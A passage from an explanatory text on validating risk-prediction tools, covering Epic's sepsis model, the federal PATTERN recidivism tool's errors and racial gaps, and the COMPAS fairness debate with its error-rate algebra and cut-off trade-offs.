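Hospitals have had the same trouble with formulas developed elsewhere. Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, included a model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company had built the model from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015 and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

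Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. In 2022 STAT News reported that the company had revised the model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before use. Training on local data goes further than recalibration because it can change the model's weights and therefore how it ranks patients. A large hospital has enough cases to do this, unlike a small county.

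Later tests suggested that location was only part of the problem. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the original model in nine hospitals of a single network and found AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, counted only the predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. Part of the model's apparent accuracy had come from signs that doctors were already acting, such as orders for antibiotics, so retraining it on another hospital's orders would not make it an early warning.

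## PATTERN: the federal prison tool and its yearly checks

The federal prison system releases about 40,000 people a year, more than enough to test a risk-assessment tool, while small counties have too few cases to test the tools they borrow. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to create a tool that estimates every federal prisoner's risk of recidivism, and to validate it each year. The tool is called PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). The yearly reviews caught serious errors, and officials corrected most of the clerical ones within about a year, but they have not fixed the racial gaps in the forecasts.

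### What the law asked for

The Act gave the attorney general 210 days to release the system. A government shutdown took up some of that time, and the developers did not get their contract until April 2019. They included Grant Duwe, who had also worked on Minnesota's MnSTARR. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2019) introduced PATTERN in July 2019, on the last day allowed.

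The National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the first review by the Justice Department's research agency, describes the yearly checks that PATTERN must undergo. Each review must validate the tool statistically, confirm that scores are based on things that can change in prison, and compare recidivism among prisoners from different demographic groups who have the same classification. Officials must also reduce any disparities they find "to the greatest extent possible".

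A prisoner's risk level affects how soon they can leave. Prisoners without a disqualifying offence earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days. Disqualifying offences include most violent and sexual crimes. Eligible prisoners at minimum or low risk earn 15 days if their level has not risen over two assessments in a row. Over 720 days, that is 240 days of credit at the lower rate and 360 at the higher one. The first 365 days of credit bring forward release to community supervision, and any further days count towards an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement.

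The level matters even more when a prisoner tries to use the credits. People at medium or high risk must petition a warden for approval. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, found that the Bureau of Prisons approved 36 of 304 such petitions in two years, all from people at medium risk. About 25,000 prisoners who could earn credits were at medium or high risk at the end of 2024. Unless their level falls, most of them will earn credits they cannot use.

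### Four scales and one prisoner

PATTERN has two scales for men and two for women. For each sex, one scale covers general recidivism, meaning any new arrest apart from minor traffic offences, or a return to federal prison, within three years of release. The other covers new arrests for violence. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists the points for the current version, 1.3, and the cut-offs in force since April 2022. A person's overall risk level is the higher of their levels on the two scales. The table gives the score at which each level begins. Anyone scoring below the low range is classed as minimum risk.

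| Scale | Low from | Medium from | High from | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 6 | 40 | 55 | 109 |
| Men, violent | 8 | 25 | 32 | 71 |
| Women, general | 8 | 39 | 53 | 102 |
| Women, violent | 2 | 12 | 18 | 30 |

The next table shows PATTERN scores for a hypothetical man serving a sentence for mail theft, at ages 28 and 31. Each pair lists his points on the general scale, then the violent scale. He has never tried to escape, has had no serious misconduct report and has kept up his payments to victims, so the remaining items add no points.

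| Item | At 28 | Points | At 31 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 28 | 28, 16 | 31 | 21, 12 |
| Criminal history points | 5 | 16, 6 | 5 | 16, 6 |
| Last violent act, a minor one | 3 years ago | 5, 10 | 6 years ago | 3, 6 |
| Schooling | No diploma, not enrolled | 0, 0 | High-school equivalency | −2, −2 |
| Drug treatment | Needed, not done | 0, 0 | Non-residential course | −2, −1 |
| Misconduct reports | None | 0, 0 | One, over a year ago | 1, 1 |
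| Other programmes completed | None | 0, 0 | Three | −6, −2 |
| Work programmes completed | None | 0, 0 | One | −1, −1 |
| Total | | 49, 32 | | 30, 19 |
| Level | | Medium, high | | Low, low |

His overall level drops from high to low, so he can now use his credits. If he had stayed out of trouble for the three years but finished no courses, he would have 40 and 24 points, and the general score would leave him at medium risk by one point.

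GAO counts 11 of PATTERN's 15 items as dynamic and four as static, but the static ones carry more weight. Age and criminal history can supply 75 of the 109 points on the men's general scale. A man under 26 with the longest criminal record starts with those 75. A diploma, residential drug treatment, two work programmes and eleven other courses would lower his score by 20 points to 55, the lowest score in the high range. A man over 60 with the same record and courses would have 20 points and be rated low risk.

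### Errors in the first version

Prisons began using PATTERN, then in version 1.2, in January 2020. That August the National Institute of Justice hired two outside researchers, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to review it. They found misprints in the published scoring tables. On the women's violent scale, for example, a long criminal record could add 20 points instead of 10. The Bureau of Prisons corrected the tables and reassessed the 1,745 people whose risk level had been wrong.

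The data used to set the weights had more serious faults. The developers accidentally counted joining a programme as finishing it, and counted each day of work in the prison factories as a separate work programme. They also measured age and 11 other facts at release, although prisons score them at each assessment. An error in one item can distort the weights of the others. When Hester and Labrecque refitted the model with corrected data, 37 of its 60 weights changed.

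They then rescored everyone in federal prison on 28 November 2020 with the corrected weights. About 11% of men and 10% of women changed risk level. The table shows those who moved between low and medium, the change that matters most for credits.

| | Wrongly rated low | Wrongly rated medium | Share of all prisoners of that sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,337 | 2,793 | 4.2% |
| Women | 248 | 100 | 4.5% |

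The National Institute of Justice said no one had lost credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners out of programmes. But the Bureau was also using the risk level, among other factors, to decide whom to send to home confinement, so a wrong rating could have kept someone in prison. The Institute first announced that the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people whose level differed. It then cut the number to the 1,745 affected by misprints, because the attorney general had not approved the new weights. The others kept ratings based on weights that officials knew came from faulty data.

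Hand scoring caused more errors than the weights did. The Bureau's research office compared the risk levels staff had recorded with those a computer calculated from the same prisoners' records, and more than 20% did not match. Staff had saved only the final level, so the office had to collect paper forms to find out why. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), staff most often disagreed with the computer on complicated items such as misconduct and programmes, but they also made mistakes about whether someone had a sex-offence conviction. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

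That review also presented the rebuilt tool, version 1.3, whose weights come from data on 150,592 people released between fiscal years 2009 and 2013. The researchers used boosted regression, a machine-learning method that combines many small models and drops items that do not help the forecast. They then converted the weights to whole points, rounding those close to zero up to one so that the items would stay in. On the men's violent scale, the number of misconduct reports counts ten times as much as the data supported, but it adds at most three points.

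The attorney general adopted version 1.3 in April 2022. Its medium range on the general scale started at 40 points for men, instead of the 33 first proposed, and at 39 for women, instead of 35. Under the proposed cut-offs, 57% of men released in fiscal 2017 would have left prison at medium or high risk on that scale. Under the new ones, 48% of men released in fiscal 2019 would have, even though their average score was slightly higher. The false positive rate fell from 36% to 29%, and the false negative rate rose from 20% to 30%. The higher cut-offs made the tool more lenient but did not improve how well it ranked people by risk.

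### How accurate version 1.3 is

The August 2024 review covered 40,293 people released between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN did not exist for most of that time, so the researchers calculated scores from old files and followed each person for three years. The table shows recidivism by risk level at the last assessment before release.

| | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
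|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10% | 2% | 7% | 2% |
| Low | 31% | 10% | 34% | 7% |
| Medium | 59% | 21% | 56% | 17% |
| High | 78% | 39% | 70% | 21% |
| Medium and high together (PPV) | 68% | 32% | 61% | 18% |
| AUC | 0.775 | 0.770 | 0.776 | 0.745 |

These AUCs are at or above the top of the range that Fazel and colleagues found for sentencing tools. PATTERN has the advantage of using an assessment from near the end of a sentence, which includes the person's behavior in prison. Scores from the first assessment, which govern credits early in a sentence, had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75 for the same three-year outcomes.

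The violent scales are a much weaker basis for decisions about individuals. The men's scale put 16,018 men at medium or high risk, but police did not rearrest 10,849 of them for violence. 1,597 men were in the higher-risk group only because of the violent scale. The women's scale instead flagged so few women that it missed 216 of the 285 whom police later arrested for a violent offence.

### How much of a falling score is age

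Congress wanted scores that prisoners could improve. Among men with at least two assessments, the average general score fell by 7.5 points between the first and the last, and aging accounted for 2.4 of those points (32%). On the men's violent scale, the drop was smaller, and aging accounted for 47% of it. For women, aging's share was 17% on the general scale and 7% on the violent scale.

These figures cover only the age item, but points for past violence, escape attempts and recent misconduct also shrink with time. The hypothetical man lost nine points on the general scale because three years had passed, and only seven of them came from the age item. Time must therefore explain more of the improvement than the review's percentages suggest, though the review does not report how much more.

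Changes in the score do help predict reoffending. Of the men whose general risk level fell, 36% reoffended, compared with 47% of those whose level stayed the same and 65% of those whose level rose. The pattern held among men with the same first score. The National Institute of Justice concludes that people who lower their scores are at reduced risk. That is true as a forecast, but it does not show that the courses reduced their risk, because men who finish courses may already have been less likely to reoffend. GAO reports that the Bureau had completed evaluations of only two of its 48 recidivism programmes by September 2025.

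### Race

To test for racial bias, the researchers compared the reoffending rates of people of the same sex with the same score. The next table shows each group's rate minus the rate for White people, in percentage points. A negative number means PATTERN overstated the group's risk relative to White people, and a positive number means PATTERN understated it. The columns are fiscal years of release.

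| Group and scale | 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men, general | −0.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men, general | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Asian men, general | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −9.3 |
| Native American men, general | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Black women, general | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Black men, violent | +5.0 | +4.3 | +4.7 | +4.9 |

The gap for Black men on the general scale was too small to distinguish from chance among the earliest releases and has grown in every later group shown. The National Institute of Justice suggests that changes in arrest rates may have contributed. The comparison is with White men, so the gap could have grown because police arrested fewer Black men after release or because they arrested more White men. The gap for Black women cannot be only a recent trend, since it already existed in the data used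 to build the tool.

Racial and ethnic gaps in reoffending rates among people with the same score also tend to be wider near the cut-offs, where they do the most harm. Among women released in fiscal 2014 and 2015 who scored 35, then the proposed start of the medium range, about 54% of White women reoffended, compared with 44% of Black and Hispanic women.

For Native Americans, the error is larger and in the opposite direction, with PATTERN underpredicting recidivism. Only 47% of Native American men rated minimum or low on the general scale avoided recidivism, compared with 74% of White men. The National Institute of Justice says this may be because, until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national police system, so some people's criminal histories may look shorter than they are.

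Black men's results are harder to correct because the general scale overstates their risk and the violent scale understates it. Correcting both scales would lower some men's overall risk level and raise others'. PATTERN put 59% of Black men and 38% of White men at medium or high general risk. Among men who did not reoffend, the shares were 41% and 19%, a gap that partly reflects different rearrest rates.

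The simplest correction would be to adjust prisoners' scores by race, which the Justice Department has not done. According to the December 2021 review, for women released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, subtracting 6.1 points from Black women's general scores and adding 15.9 to Native American women's would bring their forecasts into line with White women's. The department's main plan is to see whether predicting new convictions instead of arrests would narrow the gaps. The Bureau announced a partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, in September 2023 to collect the data, and in January 2026 GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether this would work.

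### Late assessments and scarce courses

GAO audited how prisons use the scores, following 57,902 people who entered between June 2022 and March 2024. The Bureau completed 75% of their first risk assessments within its 28-day limit. Staff blamed the delays on having to wait for another office to calculate each sentence, which it has up to 60 days to do. Prisoners lose little when a first assessment is late, because the Bureau backdates the credits.

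A late reassessment can delay a prisoner's move to the higher rate, because earning 15 days instead of 10 takes two low or minimum ratings in a row. The Bureau met the Act's one-year limit for over 99% of reassessments but often missed its own deadlines of 180 days, or 90 days in the last year before release. The computer system did not alert staff when someone moved to the shorter schedule, and staff had to work out the next date by hand. The Bureau promised an automated fix for September 2023. In December 2025 it said work on the fix would begin only after it replaced the whole records system, which it expected to do in September 2026.

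GAO also found that records of who was taking or waiting for courses were unreliable. At nearly every prison, the records showed programmes with a single participant, and many of these entries were probably left over from the person's previous prison. One person had apparently waited more than 200 days for a course that takes six to nine months, then started and finished it on the same day. These errors probably affect few risk scores, because PATTERN counts completed courses and GAO found those records generally accurate. But they prevent the Bureau from knowing whether it offers enough courses for prisoners to lower their scores.

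Ten of the 16 prisoners whose files the Government Accountability Office read had waited more than two years for at least one programme. Only ten of the Bureau of Prisons' 48 programmes to reduce recidivism, and one of its 73 other approved activities, lower a prisoner's PATTERN score. The tool was built from old release records that lacked data on many current programmes, so a prisoner can finish a course the Bureau recommends and see no change in the score.

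A low score does not guarantee that the Bureau will apply all of a person's credits. It applied all the credits due towards supervised release for 98% of the people GAO checked, but 71% of those due an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement did not get all their credits towards it.

### Who checks, and how often

The reviews have been best at catching errors with a known right answer, such as a misprint or a miscounted programme. They have been much less effective when officials must choose between possible fixes. The December 2021 and August 2024 reviews both reported racial gaps in the general scale, and the Institute calls these gaps its leading concern, but the weights are the same as in 2022.

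The checks are also less independent than they were at the start. Hester and Labrecque found the faults in version 1.2, helped to build version 1.3 and then tested it. With Gwinn, they also wrote a journal article on the tool, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025). The results could still be right, and the published tables let others check much of the arithmetic, but another team might have questioned choices that the builders took for granted.

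The reviews have also fallen behind their yearly schedule. They came out in January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list, *AG Reports on FSA*, has no later review of PATTERN, and in January 2026 GAO still described the August 2024 review as the most recent. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new First Step Act office to oversee credits and programmes, but did not mention a new validation.

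The next review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include prisoners who had PATTERN scores before they left. It would be the first to test the tool on people it had been used on, although the pandemic and changes in policing would make the results harder to interpret. The three-year follow-up for that group ended in September 2023.

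## Why error rates differ by race

Black men in federal prison were less likely to have a new arrest than White men with the same score on PATTERN's general scale. Rearrest rates for Black and White defendants with the same COMPAS score are closer to equal, but COMPAS set off a much bigger dispute about race because its error rates differ by race. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, at almost twice the rate of White defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. The two claims are compatible, as a line of algebra shows.

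### What ProPublica counted

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped both when a woman ran after them. COMPAS gave her an 8, a high-risk score. Vernon Prater, a White 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse. One pair proves little, since any tool ranks some pairs wrongly, so the case against COMPAS depends on the thousands of records behind the story.

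ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* starts with the county's 2013 and 2014 scores for the 11,757 people whom staff had assessed before trial. Reporters matched these people by name and date of birth to court records running to 1 April 2016, and a check of 400 cases found errors in about 4%. They defined recidivism as a new offence within two years that led to a jail booking, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They treated any score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction of recidivism. The table gives the results for the Black and White defendants whom they believed they could follow for two years.

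| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| PPV | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Raising the cut-off did not remove the gap. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as a flag, Black defendants without a new arrest were three times as likely to be flagged as White defendants without one. On the separate scale for violent crime, the false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for White defendants.

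ProPublica also ran a regression, in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to score 5 or more than White defendants of the same age, sex, and past and later criminal record. Rudin and colleagues found that the score varies nonlinearly with age, which weakens that result. Their finding does not affect the table, which involves no model.

### The company's reply and an error in the data

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of bias, arguing that ProPublica had chosen statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates. PPV, the rate a judge can use when a defendant is flagged, was similar for the two groups, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that rearrest rates were also similar among defendants with the same score. For example,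 61% of Black defendants and 60% of White defendants who scored 7 were arrested again.

Three years later an economist found a mistake in the data that both sides had used. According to Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, a two-year follow-up required a score dated before 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied that limit to people without a new arrest but kept 998 people with later scores because they had already been arrested again. The mistake raised the sample's recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

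Barenstein's corrected figures lower the base rates to 43% for Black defendants and 30% for White defendants, and the PPVs to 55% and 49%. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, whom ProPublica had selected properly. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had flagged about the same share of the 998 extra recidivists as of the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's becomes a little weaker because the gap in PPV grows from four points to six, though by this measure the flags were more often wrong for White defendants.

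### Why both sides can be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four rates in ProPublica's table are tied together. Take 1,000 people with base rate *p*. The tool correctly flags 1,000 × *p* × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If the PPV is 60%, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the 1,000 × (1 − *p*) people who do not have the event gives the false positive rate, FPR:

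FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in two invented groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| People without a new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

If two groups are the same size and more people in Group A reoffend, a tool that misses the same share of recidivists in each group will correctly flag more people in Group A. If the share of flagged people who reoffend (the positive predictive value, or PPV) is also the same in both groups, the tool will wrongly flag more people in Group A too. Group A has fewer non-recidivists, so its false positive rate is higher. An imperfect tool therefore cannot have equal PPVs, equal false positive rates and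 equal false negative rates when the groups' base rates of reoffending differ.

In Broward County, the odds of a new arrest, *p*/(1 − *p*), were 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. COMPAS also flagged 72% of Black recidivists but only 52% of White ones, because Black defendants' scores were generally higher and the same cut-off applied to everyone. Black defendants' slightly higher PPV partly offset these differences, contributing a factor of 0.85. Multiplying the three ratios (1.63 × 1.38 × 0.85) gives 1.9, the ratio between the false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for White defendants. Chouldechova calculated that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to match White defendants' while holding PPV equal would require the tool to miss about 70% of Black recidivists instead of 28%.

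Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on any cut-off. They set three conditions for a score that gives each person a probability:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who do not have the event have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do have the event have the same average score in both groups.

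No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts every case perfectly or the groups have the same base rate.

Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of its members who have the event, and *y* the average score of those who do not. If a tool is calibrated, the group's average score equals its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). If two groups have different base rates but the same *x* and *y*, this equation holds for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means perfect prediction. A tool that almost meets the three conditions (calibration, equal *x* across groups and equal *y* across groups) must predict almost perfectly or serve groups with almost equal base rates.

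Equal base rates make it possible to meet the fairness conditions, but the simplest way to do so is to give everyone the same score, which doesn't help a judge tell defendants apart. With a more informative score and one cut-off, error rates can still differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe two groups with the same average risk, one of which has more people at the extremes. More of that group will be above a high cut-off, and more of its members will be wrongly classified as high risk.

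### Whether the gaps could be chance

The 21-point gap in Broward County's false positive rates is too large to be explained by chance. It is about 13 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The four-point gap in PPV is about twice its standard error, which is near the usual threshold for statistical significance.

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) tested more generally whether differences in error rates could be due to chance. Joshi split recidivism data from the National Institute of Justice into 250 parts and tested four kinds of model on each part after training them on the other 249. This gave 250 estimates of each error rate for each group. Among people who did not reoffend, all four models wrongly predicted recidivism more often for Black people, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Joshi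 reports these errors as false negatives because the study treats not reoffending as the positive result.

The gaps were far too consistent to be due to chance, though the study's stated certainty is probably too high. Any two of the 250 training sets share nearly all their records, so the estimates are not independent. Statistical significance also doesn't identify the cause, and Chouldechova's equation shows that a difference in base rates alone can produce gaps like these.

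### One cut-off for everyone

The algebra does not settle which rate a court should equalise. Berk, Heidari and colleagues describe at least six kinds of fairness in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the strongest case for keeping calibrated scores and a single cut-off. Suppose holding a defendant does a fraction *c* as much harm as a violent crime. A court then does the most good by detaining everyone whose chance of a violent crime exceeds *c* and releasing everyone else, whatever their race. To equalise false positive rates, it would have to use separate cut-offs, such as 20% for Black defendants and 10% for White defendants. It would then jail a White defendant with a 15% risk and release a Black defendant with the same risk.

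They estimated the cost of such rules for 3,377 Broward defendants, using their own model of violent arrests. Every rule detained 30% of defendants.

| Rule | Extra violent crime by released defendants, compared with one cut-off | Share of detainees whom one cut-off would have released |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for each race | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions | 4% | 10% |

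These are relative increases. If 10 of every 100 released defendants would have been arrested for a violent crime under the single cut-off, a 7% increase would raise that to 10.7. However, among defendants with no later arrest for a violent crime, the single cut-off would have detained 31% of those who were Black and 14% of those who were White.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues use an invented case to show that calibration is also a weaker safeguard than its defenders sometimes suggest. Suppose that 20% of Black defendants and 20% of White defendants would commit a violent crime, and that a court detains anyone with a risk of 30% or more. A dishonest official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores White defendants' records and gives all of them 20%. Every score is calibrated, yet the court detains only the Black defendants scored at 40%. Corbett-Davies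 and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had done this on purpose, but a careless designer could produce the same effect. A company that defends its tool as calibrated should therefore also have to show that the tool separates high and low risks about equally well in each group. This defence does not work for a tool like PATTERN, whose scores are not calibrated by race.

### Equal error rates

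The case for equal error rates focuses on the people a tool misjudges. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that people who never have the predicted event have done nothing to warrant a higher score than similar people in another group. A wrongly flagged defendant gets little comfort from knowing that flags are correct equally often in every group.

Chouldechova calculated how the gaps in error rates would affect sentences if every flagged offender received 12 months more than an unflagged one. At Broward's rates, Black offenders would serve an average of 2.6 months longer than white offenders among people with no new arrest, and 2.4 months longer among people with one. These differences are 12 months multiplied by the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, respectively. When Chouldechova applied the scores to Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges, the same pattern appeared for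 every class of charge except the most serious, which had too few cases to tell.

Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds that COMPAS flagged a Black defendant were 2.6 times the odds for a White defendant. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, past offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds for Black defendants were still 1.7 times as high.

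Chouldechova suggests that courts may sometimes do best to let PPV differ between groups, for example by using separate cut-offs. The main objection is that this treats two people with the same risk differently because of race. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, discuss this criticism under the name "latent affirmative action". Another problem is practical, because if a flag means a different chance of rearrest for each race, a judge who knows this has a reason to read the same flag differently depending on the defendant's race.

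Wu and colleagues propose a compromise in which a designer would choose how much worse one kind of error is than the other, minimise the weighted total of errors, and keep the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other instead of exactly equal. This would be easier to achieve and would make the choice of weights explicit. But limiting only the gap in false negative rates may leave the disparity that ProPublica reported. Groups A and B, for example, have identical false negative rates but false positive rates of 40% and 17%.

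Which error rate to equalise also depends on what happens to the people a tool flags. If a high score gets someone a place in a treatment programme, a wrong flag may do little harm, and the people who lose out are those the tool misses. In Broward County, the tool missed a larger share of White reoffenders than of Black reoffenders.

### If arrests are the wrong measure

The analysis so far takes the base rates as given. But groups that offend equally often can have different rearrest rates if police catch more of the offenders in one of them, as in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods. A tool calibrated to arrests will then give higher scores to the group whose offenders are caught more often, and the mathematical conflict between the fairness conditions will come partly from the arrest records. Chouldechova acknowledges this problem. In 2015 American police cleared 46% of violent crimes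 and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may well have reoffended.

This is a good reason to distrust the base rates, but it does not show which way to correct them. Fogliato and colleagues found that police generally arrested White robbery and assault offenders at higher rates than Black ones, so for those crimes, measuring actual offending instead of arrests could widen the racial gap in base rates. Predicting only violent arrests would not make the error rates equal either. ProPublica found that false positive rates on the violent scale differed by a factor of two.

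In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai build on the same criticism, arguing that if rearrest is a biased outcome, losing some accuracy in predicting it is not a real loss to public safety. They trained a model on the COMPAS data and adjusted it to rate equal shares of each racial group as high risk. Accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. However, they defined high risk as a COMPAS score of 6 or more, so these figures measure how well the model reproduced COMPAS, not how well it predicted arrests.

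The article also compares the predictions with later arrests. By that measure, the adjustment raised the number of wrong predictions from 321 to 424. The article labels the two kinds of error inconsistently, but its explanation implies that wrongful high-risk ratings fell from 90 to 3, while missed recidivists rose from 231 to 421. The adjusted model therefore probably reached equality by rating very few people as high risk. Whether this is a real loss of accuracy depends on how many of the 421 had committed a crime for which police would have arrested anyone, whatever their race, and no dataset records this. The article argues convincingly that the usual estimates of how much accuracy fairness sacrifices are uncertain, but less convincingly that the loss is close to zero.

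Designers can remove some of the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy by leaving out certain inputs. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied Broward defendants from 2013 to 2016 and found that adding data on their neighbourhoods improved the forecast only negligibly but substantially widened the racial gap in false positive rates. When base rates differ, a tool with equal PPVs must have some gap in error rates, but the gap in an existing tool can be larger than necessary.

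### Giving up the forecast

Opponents of risk scores argue that if every imperfect score gives some group a legitimate complaint, courts should not decide anyone's liberty by prediction, and that debating which score is fairest distracts from reducing detention. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem applies to human judgment as much as to formulas. A judge who detains people because they seem dangerous will also make uneven errors when base rates differ between groups. Since judges rarely write down a probability, nobody can check their errors as easily as ProPublica checked those of COMPAS.

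Abolishing the score therefore helps only if courts also stop predicting who will reoffend, as Harcourt proposed. A county that releases everyone charged with a misdemeanour has a false positive rate of zero for both races in those cases. But it also accepts any new offences they commit, including some by people whom a score would have flagged.

Courts can also keep the forecast but attach lighter consequences to it. In Chouldechova's calculation, the racial difference in time served is the gap in error rates multiplied by the extra sentence for being flagged as high risk. If that extra sentence were three months instead of 12, the average difference for people who never have a new arrest would fall from 2.6 months to less than three weeks. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a similar point about bail, where a county could replace detention with community supervision or offer released defendants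 services that reduce reoffending.

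## Cut-offs and automatic consequences

Lighter consequences for a high score reduce the harm of a wrong flag, but someone still has to decide whom to flag. A formula gives a number, such as a 32% chance of returning to prison, and officials decide whether that number is "low" or "high" when they choose the cut-off.

Suppose 1,000 prisoners are due for parole hearings, and 300 of them would return to prison if released. A tool scores them from 1 to 5. The five groups contain 200, 250, 250, 200 and 100 people, and their chances of returning are 10%, 20%, 32%, 45% and 60%. The table shows what happens if the state denies parole to everyone at or above a given score.

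| Denied parole | People denied | Of these, would not have returned | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 2 to 5 | 800 | 520 | 74% | 7% |
| Scores 3 to 5 | 550 | 320 | 46% | 23% |
| Scores 4 and 5 | 300 | 150 | 21% | 50% |
| Score 5 only | 100 | 40 | 6% | 80% |

The formula and its AUC are the same in every row. Lowering the cut-off from 4 to 3 keeps another 250 people in prison, of whom 80 would have returned and 170 would not. An official who makes that change accepts about two needless denials for each return avoided. A validation study can provide these numbers but cannot show whether the trade-off is justified.

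Different officials and agencies decide on cut-offs. The attorney general approved PATTERN's higher cut-offs, and Virginia's sentencing commission chose its cut-off to divert a quarter of eligible offenders from prison. Capacity also affects the choice, because a prison system cannot put more people in high security than it has beds for.

### When violence is rare

For rare events, no choice of cut-off may give a flag that is usually right. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 2% risk means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag changes those odds by a simple rule:

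odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

If a tool is ten times as likely to flag someone who will have the event as someone who will not, its likelihood ratio is 10. Odds of 1 to 49 then become 10 to 49, so 10 of every 59 flags, or 17%, are correct. For half its flags to be correct, the tool would need a likelihood ratio of 49.

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Marco Pollanen of Trent University in Canada uses this rule to argue that current tools cannot support confident decisions to detain people for future violence. The table gives the likelihood ratio a flag needs to reach each level of PPV.

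| Base rate | PPV of 25% | PPV of 50% | PPV of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 11 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Pollanen puts the likelihood ratios of current tools at about 2 to 6. In the Broward County data, COMPAS gave a high-risk flag for violence to 39.6% of the people later arrested for a violent crime and 9.2% of everyone else, a ratio of 4.3. Because 17.3% of that sample had such an arrest, 47% of the people flagged were later arrested for a violent crime. At a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of the months before trial, that figure would be 12%, and a court would have to detain eight or nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence.

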